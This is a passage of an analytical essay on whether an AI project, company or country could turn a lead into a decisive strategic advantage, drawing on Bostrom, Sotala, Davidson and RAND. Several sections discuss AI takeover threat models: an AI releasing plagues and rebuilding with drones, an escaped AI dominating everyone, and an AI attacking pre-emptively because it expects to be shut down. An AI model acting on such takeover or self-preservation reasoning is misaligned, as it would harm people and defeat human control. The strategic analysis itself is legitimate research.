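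Kokotajlo also claims that the conquerors' technology was better than their enemies', "but not that much better", and that experience and diplomacy accounted for the rest of their advantage. This seems right for the Portuguese but is hard to believe for the Spanish, who had steel, guns and horses when the Aztecs and Incas had none. The Spanish were also about 5,000 years ahead in wheeled vehicles, which Europeans had used since about 3500 BC and which reached the Americas only after Columbus.

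The American conquests show that a project can start with a tiny share of the world's resources and still win, which is a good answer to Christiano's calculation. They don't show that it could win with a lead of a few months. The Spanish took until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, to complete their control of the Inca empire, and a project whose rivals were only months behind wouldn't have that long. For much of those forty years, the Spanish governed through puppet rulers while putting down rebellions and fighting each other.

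### The American nuclear monopoly

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The American nuclear monopoly has a great advantage over the conquests as a precedent because we know how long the lead lasted. The United States was the only country with the most powerful weapon in the world for 49 months, and it didn't take over.

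Bostrom thinks the United States may have been able to use its early nuclear monopoly to dominate all other countries. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival nuclear programme, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both urged at the time. It could also have used the bomb to bargain for a strong world government. In 1946 it tried a version of this, the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union would have been outvoted.

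*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes American restraint during the four-year nuclear monopoly to ethical and political constraints. The reading group offered a different explanation, that a few bombs wouldn't have stopped the Soviet army. If restraint was the reason, a less restrained actor could have won with the same lead, but if the US couldn't have won, even four years alone with a revolutionary weapon was too short.

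The second explanation seems better for the first year or two, when the US had very few bombs. A lead has to last long enough to turn an invention into large numbers of working weapons. A project can copy software at once, but drones and missiles still have to be built in factories. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that, even in a fast takeoff, armed forces take far longer to test a breakthrough and rewrite their plans around it than scientists take to make one.

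Restraint probably became more important as the arsenal grew. Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might use an advantage that a human government would leave unused:

- Governments don't gamble everything. A state won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it if the chance rose to 11%.
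- People often follow moral rules or settle for a good enough result. An AI might simply choose whatever promised the most.
- Leaders know that revolutions rarely turn out as planned, which makes them cautious about drastic steps. A superintelligence might be able to predict the results better.
- Conspirators have to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 can then do the same to the other 25. A single AI with one set of goals wouldn't have this problem.

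Nuclear war would have killed enormous numbers of people. A country would be much more tempted to disarm all the others if it could do so safely and without hurting anybody. The same applies to AIs and to humans with a large enough technological lead.

The lead a project needs also depends on how much risk it will accept. An actor that needs near certainty of winning will attack only with a very large lead, while one that accepts even odds may attack with a much smaller one. A member of the reading group argued that the US, during its atomic monopoly, would hardly have accepted a 50% chance of destruction in return for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but that an AI that cared about the resources of distant galaxies might accept those odds.

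Bostrom's reasons are strongest for an AI that acts for itself and has goals that are never satisfied. They don't apply to a company or government whose people still make the decisions, however good its AI is. A hundred people who control a project distrust one another as much as the members of any other conspiracy do.

### One step ahead or fifteen?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI progress is fairly continuous, there may be no level of capability that would let a project dominate rivals just one level behind. If we number the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, a project at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. This challenges the view, often held by people who want their country to race for advanced AI, that the first to reach some level will dominate everyone who hasn't.

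They support this with research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe think countries are rather unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been slow. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) similarly concludes that a small lead usually isn't enough. It notes that rivals can develop different strengths or make their own breakthroughs instead of copying the leader, and that there may be no single discovery that would decide the contest.

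The levels in this picture are only illustrative, so we need a scale to judge the gap between 15 and 30. Suppose each step is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, the best open-weight models were about eight steps behind the leaders in early 2026. The leaders had taken four months to advance eight steps, so the fifteen steps from 15 to 30 would have taken them seven or eight months.

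By this conversion, a project can be many steps ahead without being many years ahead. If AI research became ten times as fast, a project could be fifteen steps ahead of a rival that was only about three weeks behind. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen if algorithmic improvements don't soon run into diminishing returns. Their objection, like Bostrom's rule, therefore depends on the speed of takeoff, and is much stronger against a slow takeoff than a fast one.

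Theft is another of their reasons for doubting that a project could get fifteen steps ahead. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Moving to level four or five would take much longer than a few months. A state that stole the leading model could erase most of a fifteen-step gap at once, if it had the skill and chips to use the model. Rivals who expected to lose might also try sabotage.

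The leading project might also fail to dominate because it loses control of its own AI, and faster progress makes this more likely. No government or company would then have a decisive advantage. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that the world would stay multipolar, because the escaped AI might dominate everyone, including the project that built it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these considerations is conclusive, and that we should only "modestly" lower our estimate of what winning the race would bring. That seems about right. They have shown that being first isn't automatically enough to dominate, but nobody has measured how many steps ahead a project would have to be.

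### Winning with one superior ability

Counting steps assumes that an AI gets better at everything together. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that an AI might need only one good enough ability. If it can attack in a way people can't defend against, it may win without a sudden takeoff and without being much more intelligent than its opponents overall. Sotala's example is an AI that is exceptionally good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that ruin human society. It then uses drones from factories it has bought legally to build what it needs to keep running and to occupy abandoned buildings.

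A small lead could be enough because attacking is often easier than defending. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so defenders have to stop every attack. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do. Schneier also says that society has mostly won anyway, because attackers couldn't do enough damage to destroy it. The main uncertainty in Sotala's argument is whether the damage will stay that limited as technology improves.

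The necessary lead also depends on the AI's goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could use a method that destroyed civilisation if this removed a threat to its work. An AI whose goal is to make the people alive today happy would need a gentler method, which would probably take more skill and therefore a larger lead.

Any AI would also have to survive its own attack. If it depended on power stations that people run, destroying society would cut off its electricity. This is the hardest of Sotala's conditions to meet at present, because the AI would also need replacement chips. Even the richest companies have trouble getting enough memory and chip packaging while the world economy is working. The mathematician Vadim Kosoy pointed out in a comment on Sotala's post that the problem will shrink as people automate more of their infrastructure.

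Another problem is that the scenario describes one AI against human defenders. In a world with several leading projects, the defenders would have AI only a few months behind, and could use it to detect attacks, develop vaccines and repair software. The attacker would need an advantage over those systems too. But the defenders' AI would offer little protection where a defence takes longer to put in place than the gap between the projects. A rival AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to make and distribute billions of doses.

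Sotala adds that an AI might attack before it was sure of winning. If it expected people to shut it down, it might act even though it doubted that it could rebuild afterwards, because a small chance of success would be better than none. The attack could do terrible damage without giving the AI control of anything. Sotala later proposed a weaker category for such cases, a "major strategic advantage", which requires only the ability to cause a global catastrophe. An AI could have that ability long before it was far enough ahead to rule.

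## Could a leader outgrow everyone else without using force?

A country that produced more than 99% of the world's output could have a decisive strategic advantage, even without a plague or a new weapon. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country might reach that share just by growing faster than everybody else. His argument covers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

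White House economists have taken up a similar question. Their *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest. A few months later, in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economists asked whether AI could cause a second such divergence.

### Why the larger economy might pull away

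Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. As long as they all grow at the same rate, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all human work. A country could then use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. The rest of the argument depends on this acceleration, but most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges.

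Davidson illustrates such growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. This is Hoffman's growth rule with a returns exponent of 2, applied to a whole economy, so an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. With k = 0.01, two economies that start at 60 and 40 and have no contact with each other develop like this:

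| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

If one unit of time is 20 years, the larger economy starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller one at 2%, and the larger economy reaches its 86% share after 30 years. The curve stops being meaningful a little over three years later, when the larger economy would become infinite.

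As in Hoffman's model, the leader stays the same number of years ahead while the ratio between the two economies grows. In one of Davidson's examples, the leader's economy is 50% larger and both economies are growing at 3% a year, which puts the leader 14 years ahead. By the time output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks.

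### Trading partners and the 50% threshold

Neither economy in the table trades, but real countries that trade with each other grow together, so we should compare trading blocs. The US produces about 25% of the world's output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world alone, the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining 75% and outgrow it instead. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

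A country with a share below half would also find it hard to negotiate a larger one. If it stopped trading, its share would shrink towards zero, so its partners could insist on terms that left everybody's share unchanged. A leader with more than half has a stronger bargaining position because it could stop trading and still outgrow the others.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly lift the US over the threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew by a similar factor of eight relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US about 70% of world output. The same increase would give China two thirds.

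Britain's rise is a weak precedent because it took 400 years and still left Britain with less than a tenth of the world's output. It shows that new technology can multiply a small country's share, but a country that starts with a quarter of the world economy has much less room to increase its share.

An alliance might not need such a rise. By Davidson's figures, the US, the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of the world's output. That is barely enough, since losing Canada alone would put the bloc below half. A small majority also grows slowly. In the equation above, a bloc that starts with 50.5% has only 52% at t = 1.5.

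### Could the leader manage without foreign suppliers?

No country makes everything it needs. American companies, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML to make advanced chips, and if they lost access, they would have to rediscover decades of its work. Cutting off trade would therefore reduce everyone's output for a while.

Davidson replies that the leader might accept this. If every country's output fell to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell. If output were doubling every year, or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss. Threatening to cut off trade could also be enough to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

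That works only if the losses are similar on both sides. Suppose the leader's output starts at 60 and the rest of the world's at 40. If the leader's falls to a third and everyone else's falls to a half, both sides end up at 20 and the leader loses its majority. A country that relies on a few foreign monopolies could easily be the one that loses more. In a later discussion of the essay, Davidson also pointed out that ASML could wait six months and work with the second-best AI company.

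### Why copying is the hardest problem

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The other objections mean that the leader needs a larger economy or has to accept a temporary loss, but diffusion could remove its advantage altogether. Followers can imitate technologies that the leader has to discover, as Japan, South Korea and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century.

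If copying lets the smaller economy in the table grow 50% faster than the leader did at the same size, its k rises from 0.01 to 0.015. Both economies then grow at the same rate, and the shares stay at 60% and 40% however fast growth becomes. If copying helps any more than that, the smaller economy overtakes the larger one.

A government could try to stop the copying, but it would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both companies gain, but other German companies can take the robot apart and learn from it. The US could in principle charge for what those companies learn, though that would take remarkable coordination. Refusing to sell would make the US poorer in the short term, and excluding friendly democracies would offend many Americans.

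Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread in any case, because AI is most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and human labour, and most of these are outside the US. American AI systems might instruct workers in German factories how to build better robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

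The White House currently wants to achieve supremacy partly by exporting technology. If foreign customers never learned to make AI themselves, exports could keep them dependent on American AI, but they could still use it to build up their own industry.

Davidson concludes that the US or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Alternatively, a small group might seize power and use obedient AIs to run the government and block trades that would spread technology.

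Kokotajlo mentions that Britain passed laws against exporting its industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He says Britain failed to hoard the technology because a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project does.

### Can followers copy fast enough?

Kokotajlo, replying to Davidson, argued that copying might be too slow to matter. People leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's AI does research 100 times as fast as people, foreign engineers would still need months or years to copy each new product, and it would be obsolete before they finished. Kokotajlo had made a similar claim about leaks and spying in the 2019 essay on soft takeoff, though without much confidence.

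Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. Designing something is easier with a working example, so if AI makes invention 100 times as fast, it should speed up copying at least as much. Kokotajlo agreed this would be true if both sides had equally good AI, but expected the followers to have much worse AI during the period that matters.

The table shows how much the answer depends on this, assuming the leader's research runs at 100 times human speed and human engineers need a year to copy a product.

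| Speed of the follower's copying | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress in that time, in years at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 year | 100 |
| 10 times human speed | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 100 times human speed | 4 days | 1 |

A follower with no advanced AI would be hopelessly behind, but one with equally fast AI would be no further behind than countries often are today. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore strongest when the leader has a large lead in AI and refuses to sell its best systems. The leading companies are now at most months apart and sell AI to customers around the world, which supports Davidson's view. But if research ran at 100 times human speed, a lead of a few months could leave the follower with much worse AI than the leader's.

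Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether the followers could catch up afterwards. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to run out eventually, after which the followers would get equally good AI. If building the new factories and robots then took many years, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects this building to overlap with the software improvements, so that the leader would already have more than half of the useful economy by the time the improvements ran out. On this view, even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

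### Would the winners turn on each other?

An alliance that outgrew the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who expected this might refuse to join.

Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. AI might also help an alliance's members make promises they couldn't break, or the members might accept the risk that one of them breaks its promise.

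The objection seems more serious for the American-led alliance than Davidson suggests. The US would produce 25 of the bloc's 50.5 points, just under half, so with the help of any one ally it could outgrow all the others. Those allies would therefore have good reason to keep trading with countries outside the bloc, and if even a few did, the bloc would lose its majority.

### Space could make a temporary lead permanent

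Economic growth has to slow as technology approaches its physical limits. Followers could then catch up, as in the growth models that level off. But Davidson points out that a leader might use its temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else combined.

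Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output and then claims 90% of the solar system's resources. It will still have that 90% after other countries match its technology. A one-time gain that would otherwise have faded could become permanent if it peaked when expansion into space became practical.

It's less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others realised what was at stake. To get more, it would have to gain some advantage from arriving first or persuade the others that it would respect their sovereignty. The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives more weight to the competition for space, but Davidson guessed in a comment on it that there is enough room for growth on Earth to decide the outcome before anyone leaves.

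### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get ahead by automating AI research before its rivals, then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, because AI would be doing far more thinking than people.

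The leader would still need factories, machines and robots. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could buy only a tiny part of it. To outgrow everyone else, the leader would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of such capital and its monopoly lasted another nine months, that capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

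Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI reached human level. At that speed, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, or 0.4% of the amount it needed to match. Davidson later revised the appendix to say that the relevant doubling time is the one after AI has improved itself as far as it can on existing chips, which makes the company's success more plausible.

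Would a sudden gain in money make up for slower machines? The table shows how often the company's capital would have to double to reach the same target of $400 trillion.

| Capital at the start | Doubling time needed if the monopoly lasts 9 months | Doubling time needed if it lasts 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| $220 billion (Amazon's capital budget for 2026) | 0.8 months | 1.7 months |
| $1 trillion | 1.0 months | 2.1 months |
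| $10 trillion | 1.7 months | 3.4 months |

A company with a monopoly benefits less from having ten times as much money than from keeping the monopoly twice as long. A sudden gain in resources would be most useful to it if it made the monopoly last longer, for example by letting the company buy chips that its rivals would otherwise have bought.

A company has one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, whereas a government has to restrain many firms that want to sell. A company that had developed the new technologies itself would also have a strong reason to stop customers from using its AI to copy them. But the company would need help from suppliers such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits. It would also need governments not to intervene while it built industry that could produce weapons.

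### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

In Davidson's equation, the larger economy wins unless something interferes. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a model in which a lead can either grow or shrink. If it grows until the follower can no longer restore the balance, Sytsma calls it a "decisive economic advantage." The term refers to income and doesn't imply that the leader could defeat anyone in a war.

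The model compares a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it (deployment) and in hardware. In some versions it also tracks ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery. Together these determine the gap in income. Leaving out temporary head starts, the gaps change at these rates:

- **Technology:** λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
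- **Deployment:** λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap, minus a penalty if the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run
- **Hardware:** λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. A negative value means the gap closes as the follower imitates and invests. A λx of −0.14, for example, halves the technology gap every five years. The other parameters link the gaps. The leader learns from using its AI (β), finds more uses for better AI (ρ) and spends part of its extra income on hardware (μ). When hardware is the bottleneck, β applies to the hardware gap instead, because only AI that is running produces experience.

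A lead can grow for several reasons:

- If AI improves itself enough to make λx positive, a technology gap widens without any help from the other gaps.
- If hardware is plentiful, learning and deployment can reinforce each other. This "development flywheel" widens the lead if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, even when both gaps would shrink separately.
- If hardware is scarce, the leader can reinvest its income in chips, use them to run more AI and learn from the results. The lead widens if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ).

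To see how sharp the boundary is, suppose both λx and λz are −0.2, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the feedback is only 0.01 and the lead shrinks. If they are both 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead grows. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income, divided equally between better AI and wider use, then has these income ratios:

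| Years | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 21 | 1.1 | 256 |

The numbers in the last column rise so fast because the model measures gaps as logarithms, which means that doubling the gap squares the income ratio. Sytsma notes that if copying got easier as the gap widened, the lead would probably settle at a very large but finite size.

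The reinvestment loop needs a lot of spending to widen the lead. If λx and λh are both −0.2, μ must be above 0.033, even with the highest value of β that Sytsma considers. By RAND's conversion, this means spending about 3.3% of output a year on AI infrastructure. This year's worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is about 0.8% of world output. The leading countries spend a larger share, so they may be closer to the threshold.

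### What 4,000 simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). In half the runs, investment adjusted quickly to new opportunities, and in the other half it adjusted slowly. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its special advantages faded. Each run covered 20 years.

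Sytsma counted how many leaders ended up with 100 times the follower's income, which means growing about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years. Averaged over fast and slow investment, RAND's results are:

| Length of head start | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
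| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

This is the most direct evidence from either model about the effect of a temporary advantage. A head start eight times as long makes extreme dominance more common, but the lead shrinks in about a fifth of the runs however long the head start is. A head start averaging three months by itself adds only about 13% to the leader's technology, and similar amounts to its deployment and hardware, yet 42% of those runs end in a 100-fold lead.

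Of the 2,024 runs that reached this level, 1,942 (96%) included self-improving AI. The reinvestment loop caused 80 of the others, and the flywheel caused two. The flywheel is rarely the cause because the leader usually runs short of hardware as it deploys more AI, and reinvestment then becomes the main cause of growth. In RAND's shorter account of the results, the median time to a 100-fold lead is about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

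These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of what will happen. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which meant that about 62% of the runs (roughly 2,500) had self-improving AI before the simulation began. Of those runs, 78% reached a 100-fold lead, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who thinks self-improvement unlikely should therefore expect dominance far less often than the overall rate of 51%.

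The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software progress might become three to six times as fast after automation. Sytsma assumed that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals have copied what they can. So the model doesn't settle Davidson's disagreement with Kokotajlo about copying. If less than a quarter remains, the upper limit should be lower.

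Sytsma also keeps every parameter constant for 20 years. Improvements to AI software may become harder to find long before then, and a self-improving run typically takes about ten years to reach a 100-fold lead. If self-improvement stopped after two or three years, the follower would have much more time to recover. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

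### What can the follower do?

Sytsma took the runs that reached a 100-fold lead and asked what would have happened if the follower had acted when the leader's income was five times the follower's. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold lead within the 20 years.

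| Policy and strength | With self-improving AI | Without self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Once AI is improving itself, neither policy has much effect, because both mainly affect how the leader uses its AI rather than how the AI improves. Strong denial prevents about a quarter of these outcomes if the follower acts very early. Without self-improvement, strong denial nearly always works, even at a fivefold gap.

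Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improving AI better than the others. Without self-improvement, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it works three times as often as weak denial.

The simulation also assumes that the follower can carry out these policies. A country can restrict the leader's access to chips only if it, or a willing ally, controls something the leader needs, and a leader that expected restrictions would look for other suppliers.

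### When does a one-time gain decide the outcome?

In Davidson's model, a gain matters most to an actor just below half of world output. Suppose one bloc starts at 45 and everyone else at 55, with k = 0.01 as before. Without a gain, the bloc's share falls from 45% to 31% by t = 1.5. If a one-time gain first raises its output by a third, from 45 to 60, its share grows to 66% instead. An actor starting at 20 against a rival bloc of 80 would reach about 27 with the same proportional gain, and its share would still shrink towards zero. These results assume that everyone else trades as a single bloc and that nobody copies anyone else's technology.

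In RAND's model, when feedback is strong, whichever rival starts with more income pulls further ahead. A follower that started with 90% of its rival's income would have only 43% after 21 years. If a one-time gain in AI quality and deployment instead put the follower 10% ahead at the start, it would have more than twice its rival's income by then. Either of two closely matched rivals could therefore gain a lot from even a small windfall, if the feedback stayed strong for decades.

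When feedback is weak, a much larger gain adds almost nothing to the leader's eventual advantage. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income is 1.1 times as rich as the follower after 21 years, and one that starts with four times the income is 1.2 times as rich. The gain would change this result only if it strengthened the feedback itself, for example by giving the leader data that helped it learn much more from each use of its AI.

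A sudden gain in chips can let a leader outgrow everyone else for a while. Suppose learning and deployment reinforce each other strongly, but the leader has too few chips and too little income to buy more, so its lead shrinks. If it suddenly gets a large number of chips, the feedback loop can start and its lead grows until it is using all the new chips. After that, it needs enough income to keep adding hardware, or its lead starts to shrink again.

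## Could a government supply the resources, and what would rival states do?

A government could give one project a larger gain in resources than any company could arrange for itself. It could make the companies merge, send their chips to a single project, and keep funding it long after private investors would have demanded a profit. Hoffman raised the possibility that, if nobody can break away without extraordinary resources, an actor who understands this will decide to supply them. But rival governments can understand this too and respond with spies, hackers or missiles.

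### How large could a national project be?

The usual model for a government AI project is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho estimated for Epoch AI what an equivalent programme could do. They assumed the US government would pool AI companies' chips and spend as large a share of national output as the Apollo programme did at its peak, or $244 billion a year today.

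Three years of this spending would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used and about 500 times as much as any model had used when they wrote.

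The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find this much power, because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027. The Defense Production Act would also let the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. Berg and Ho were less sure how long the project would take, because companies usually do several intermediate training runs before a much larger one, and a war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for the project, could cut off its supply of chips.

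Private spending has grown so fast that these figures no longer look extraordinary. Amazon's capital budget for 2026 is close to the Apollo figure. If OpenAI quadruples its computing power this year, as Epoch AI expected, and again in 2027, it will have about 28 million H100-equivalents without a national project. Raising the world's spending on AI chips and data centres tenfold would cost about $10 trillion a year, a third of American output, and factories couldn't make the chips.

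Merging the leading projects would now add more computing power than Apollo-sized spending. At the end of 2025, the five leading projects together had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI. The chips running at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including those used for other work, had about 6.5 times as much as OpenAI. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times its previous computing power, which is worth about a year of normal growth. DeepMind could have increased its computing power at most about 2.5-fold by drawing on its parent company.

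Merging a country's AI projects doesn't give it any more chips, and a rival government can order a merger too. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, China puts nearly half of its AI computing power into one project. But China has only about 12% of the world's total, so the project would have about 6%. OpenAI alone used at least 10% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Pooling might therefore help a country with few chips keep competing, but it would need many more chips to gain a large lead.

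### What has the US government done?

The Genesis Mission is the American programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project, but it funds research in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials rather than the building of one leading AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them and companies lead only 19. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. That is a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing this year.

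The government has also moved closer to the companies. In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the government might become a part-owner of them. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation.

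A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort and keep the US ahead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). On 3 December the companies promised the task force that they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is still voluntary, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that it doesn't make clear what happens to a company that ignores it.

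None of these steps moves chips from one company to another. The companies still compete, and the US has so far encouraged several projects at once.

### The case for a national project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He mainly forecast that the US government would have some kind of project by 2027 or 2028. He expected Congress to pay trillions for chips and electricity, and the leading companies to merge "voluntarily", perhaps in a joint venture like those between the military and its contractors.

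Aschenbrenner also argued that only a government could do the job well. Private companies can't keep out Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, so a private lead would last only until somebody stole the technology. Weapons this powerful need a chain of command, and a company's chief executive shouldn't control them. A company that wants to slow down for safety has to worry about its competitors, whereas a merged project could use some of its lead to slow down. The merged project could also bring together the best scientists and every available chip.

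Others soon made similar proposals. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a programme like the Manhattan Project its top recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). Amodei was arguing that democracies should have better AI than China, and several competing companies could also achieve that.

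Two years later, Aschenbrenner's forecast looks partly right. He expected Washington to be alarmed by events such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself. AI agents did break into outside computers in 2026, but the government responded with a voluntary accord. It's still too early to call the forecast wrong, and he expected a slow start. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort began more than two years later.

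Security is the strongest of these arguments, because a lead that rivals can steal isn't much use. But a merger would put every company's best methods in one place, so a single theft would reveal all of them.

### A project this large is hard to hide

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, describe a point at which researchers know roughly what remains to be done, so that a huge effort could greatly shorten the time to human-level AI. They expect governments to become less open and cooperative rather suddenly once those governments think this point has come. A government that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on one AI project evidently thinks it has, and other governments can draw the same conclusion from its spending.

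Rival states would also be able to see the project, because the largest data centres give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. The same foresight that can lead a government to commit the resources can also lead rivals to build their own project, steal from the first one or sabotage it.

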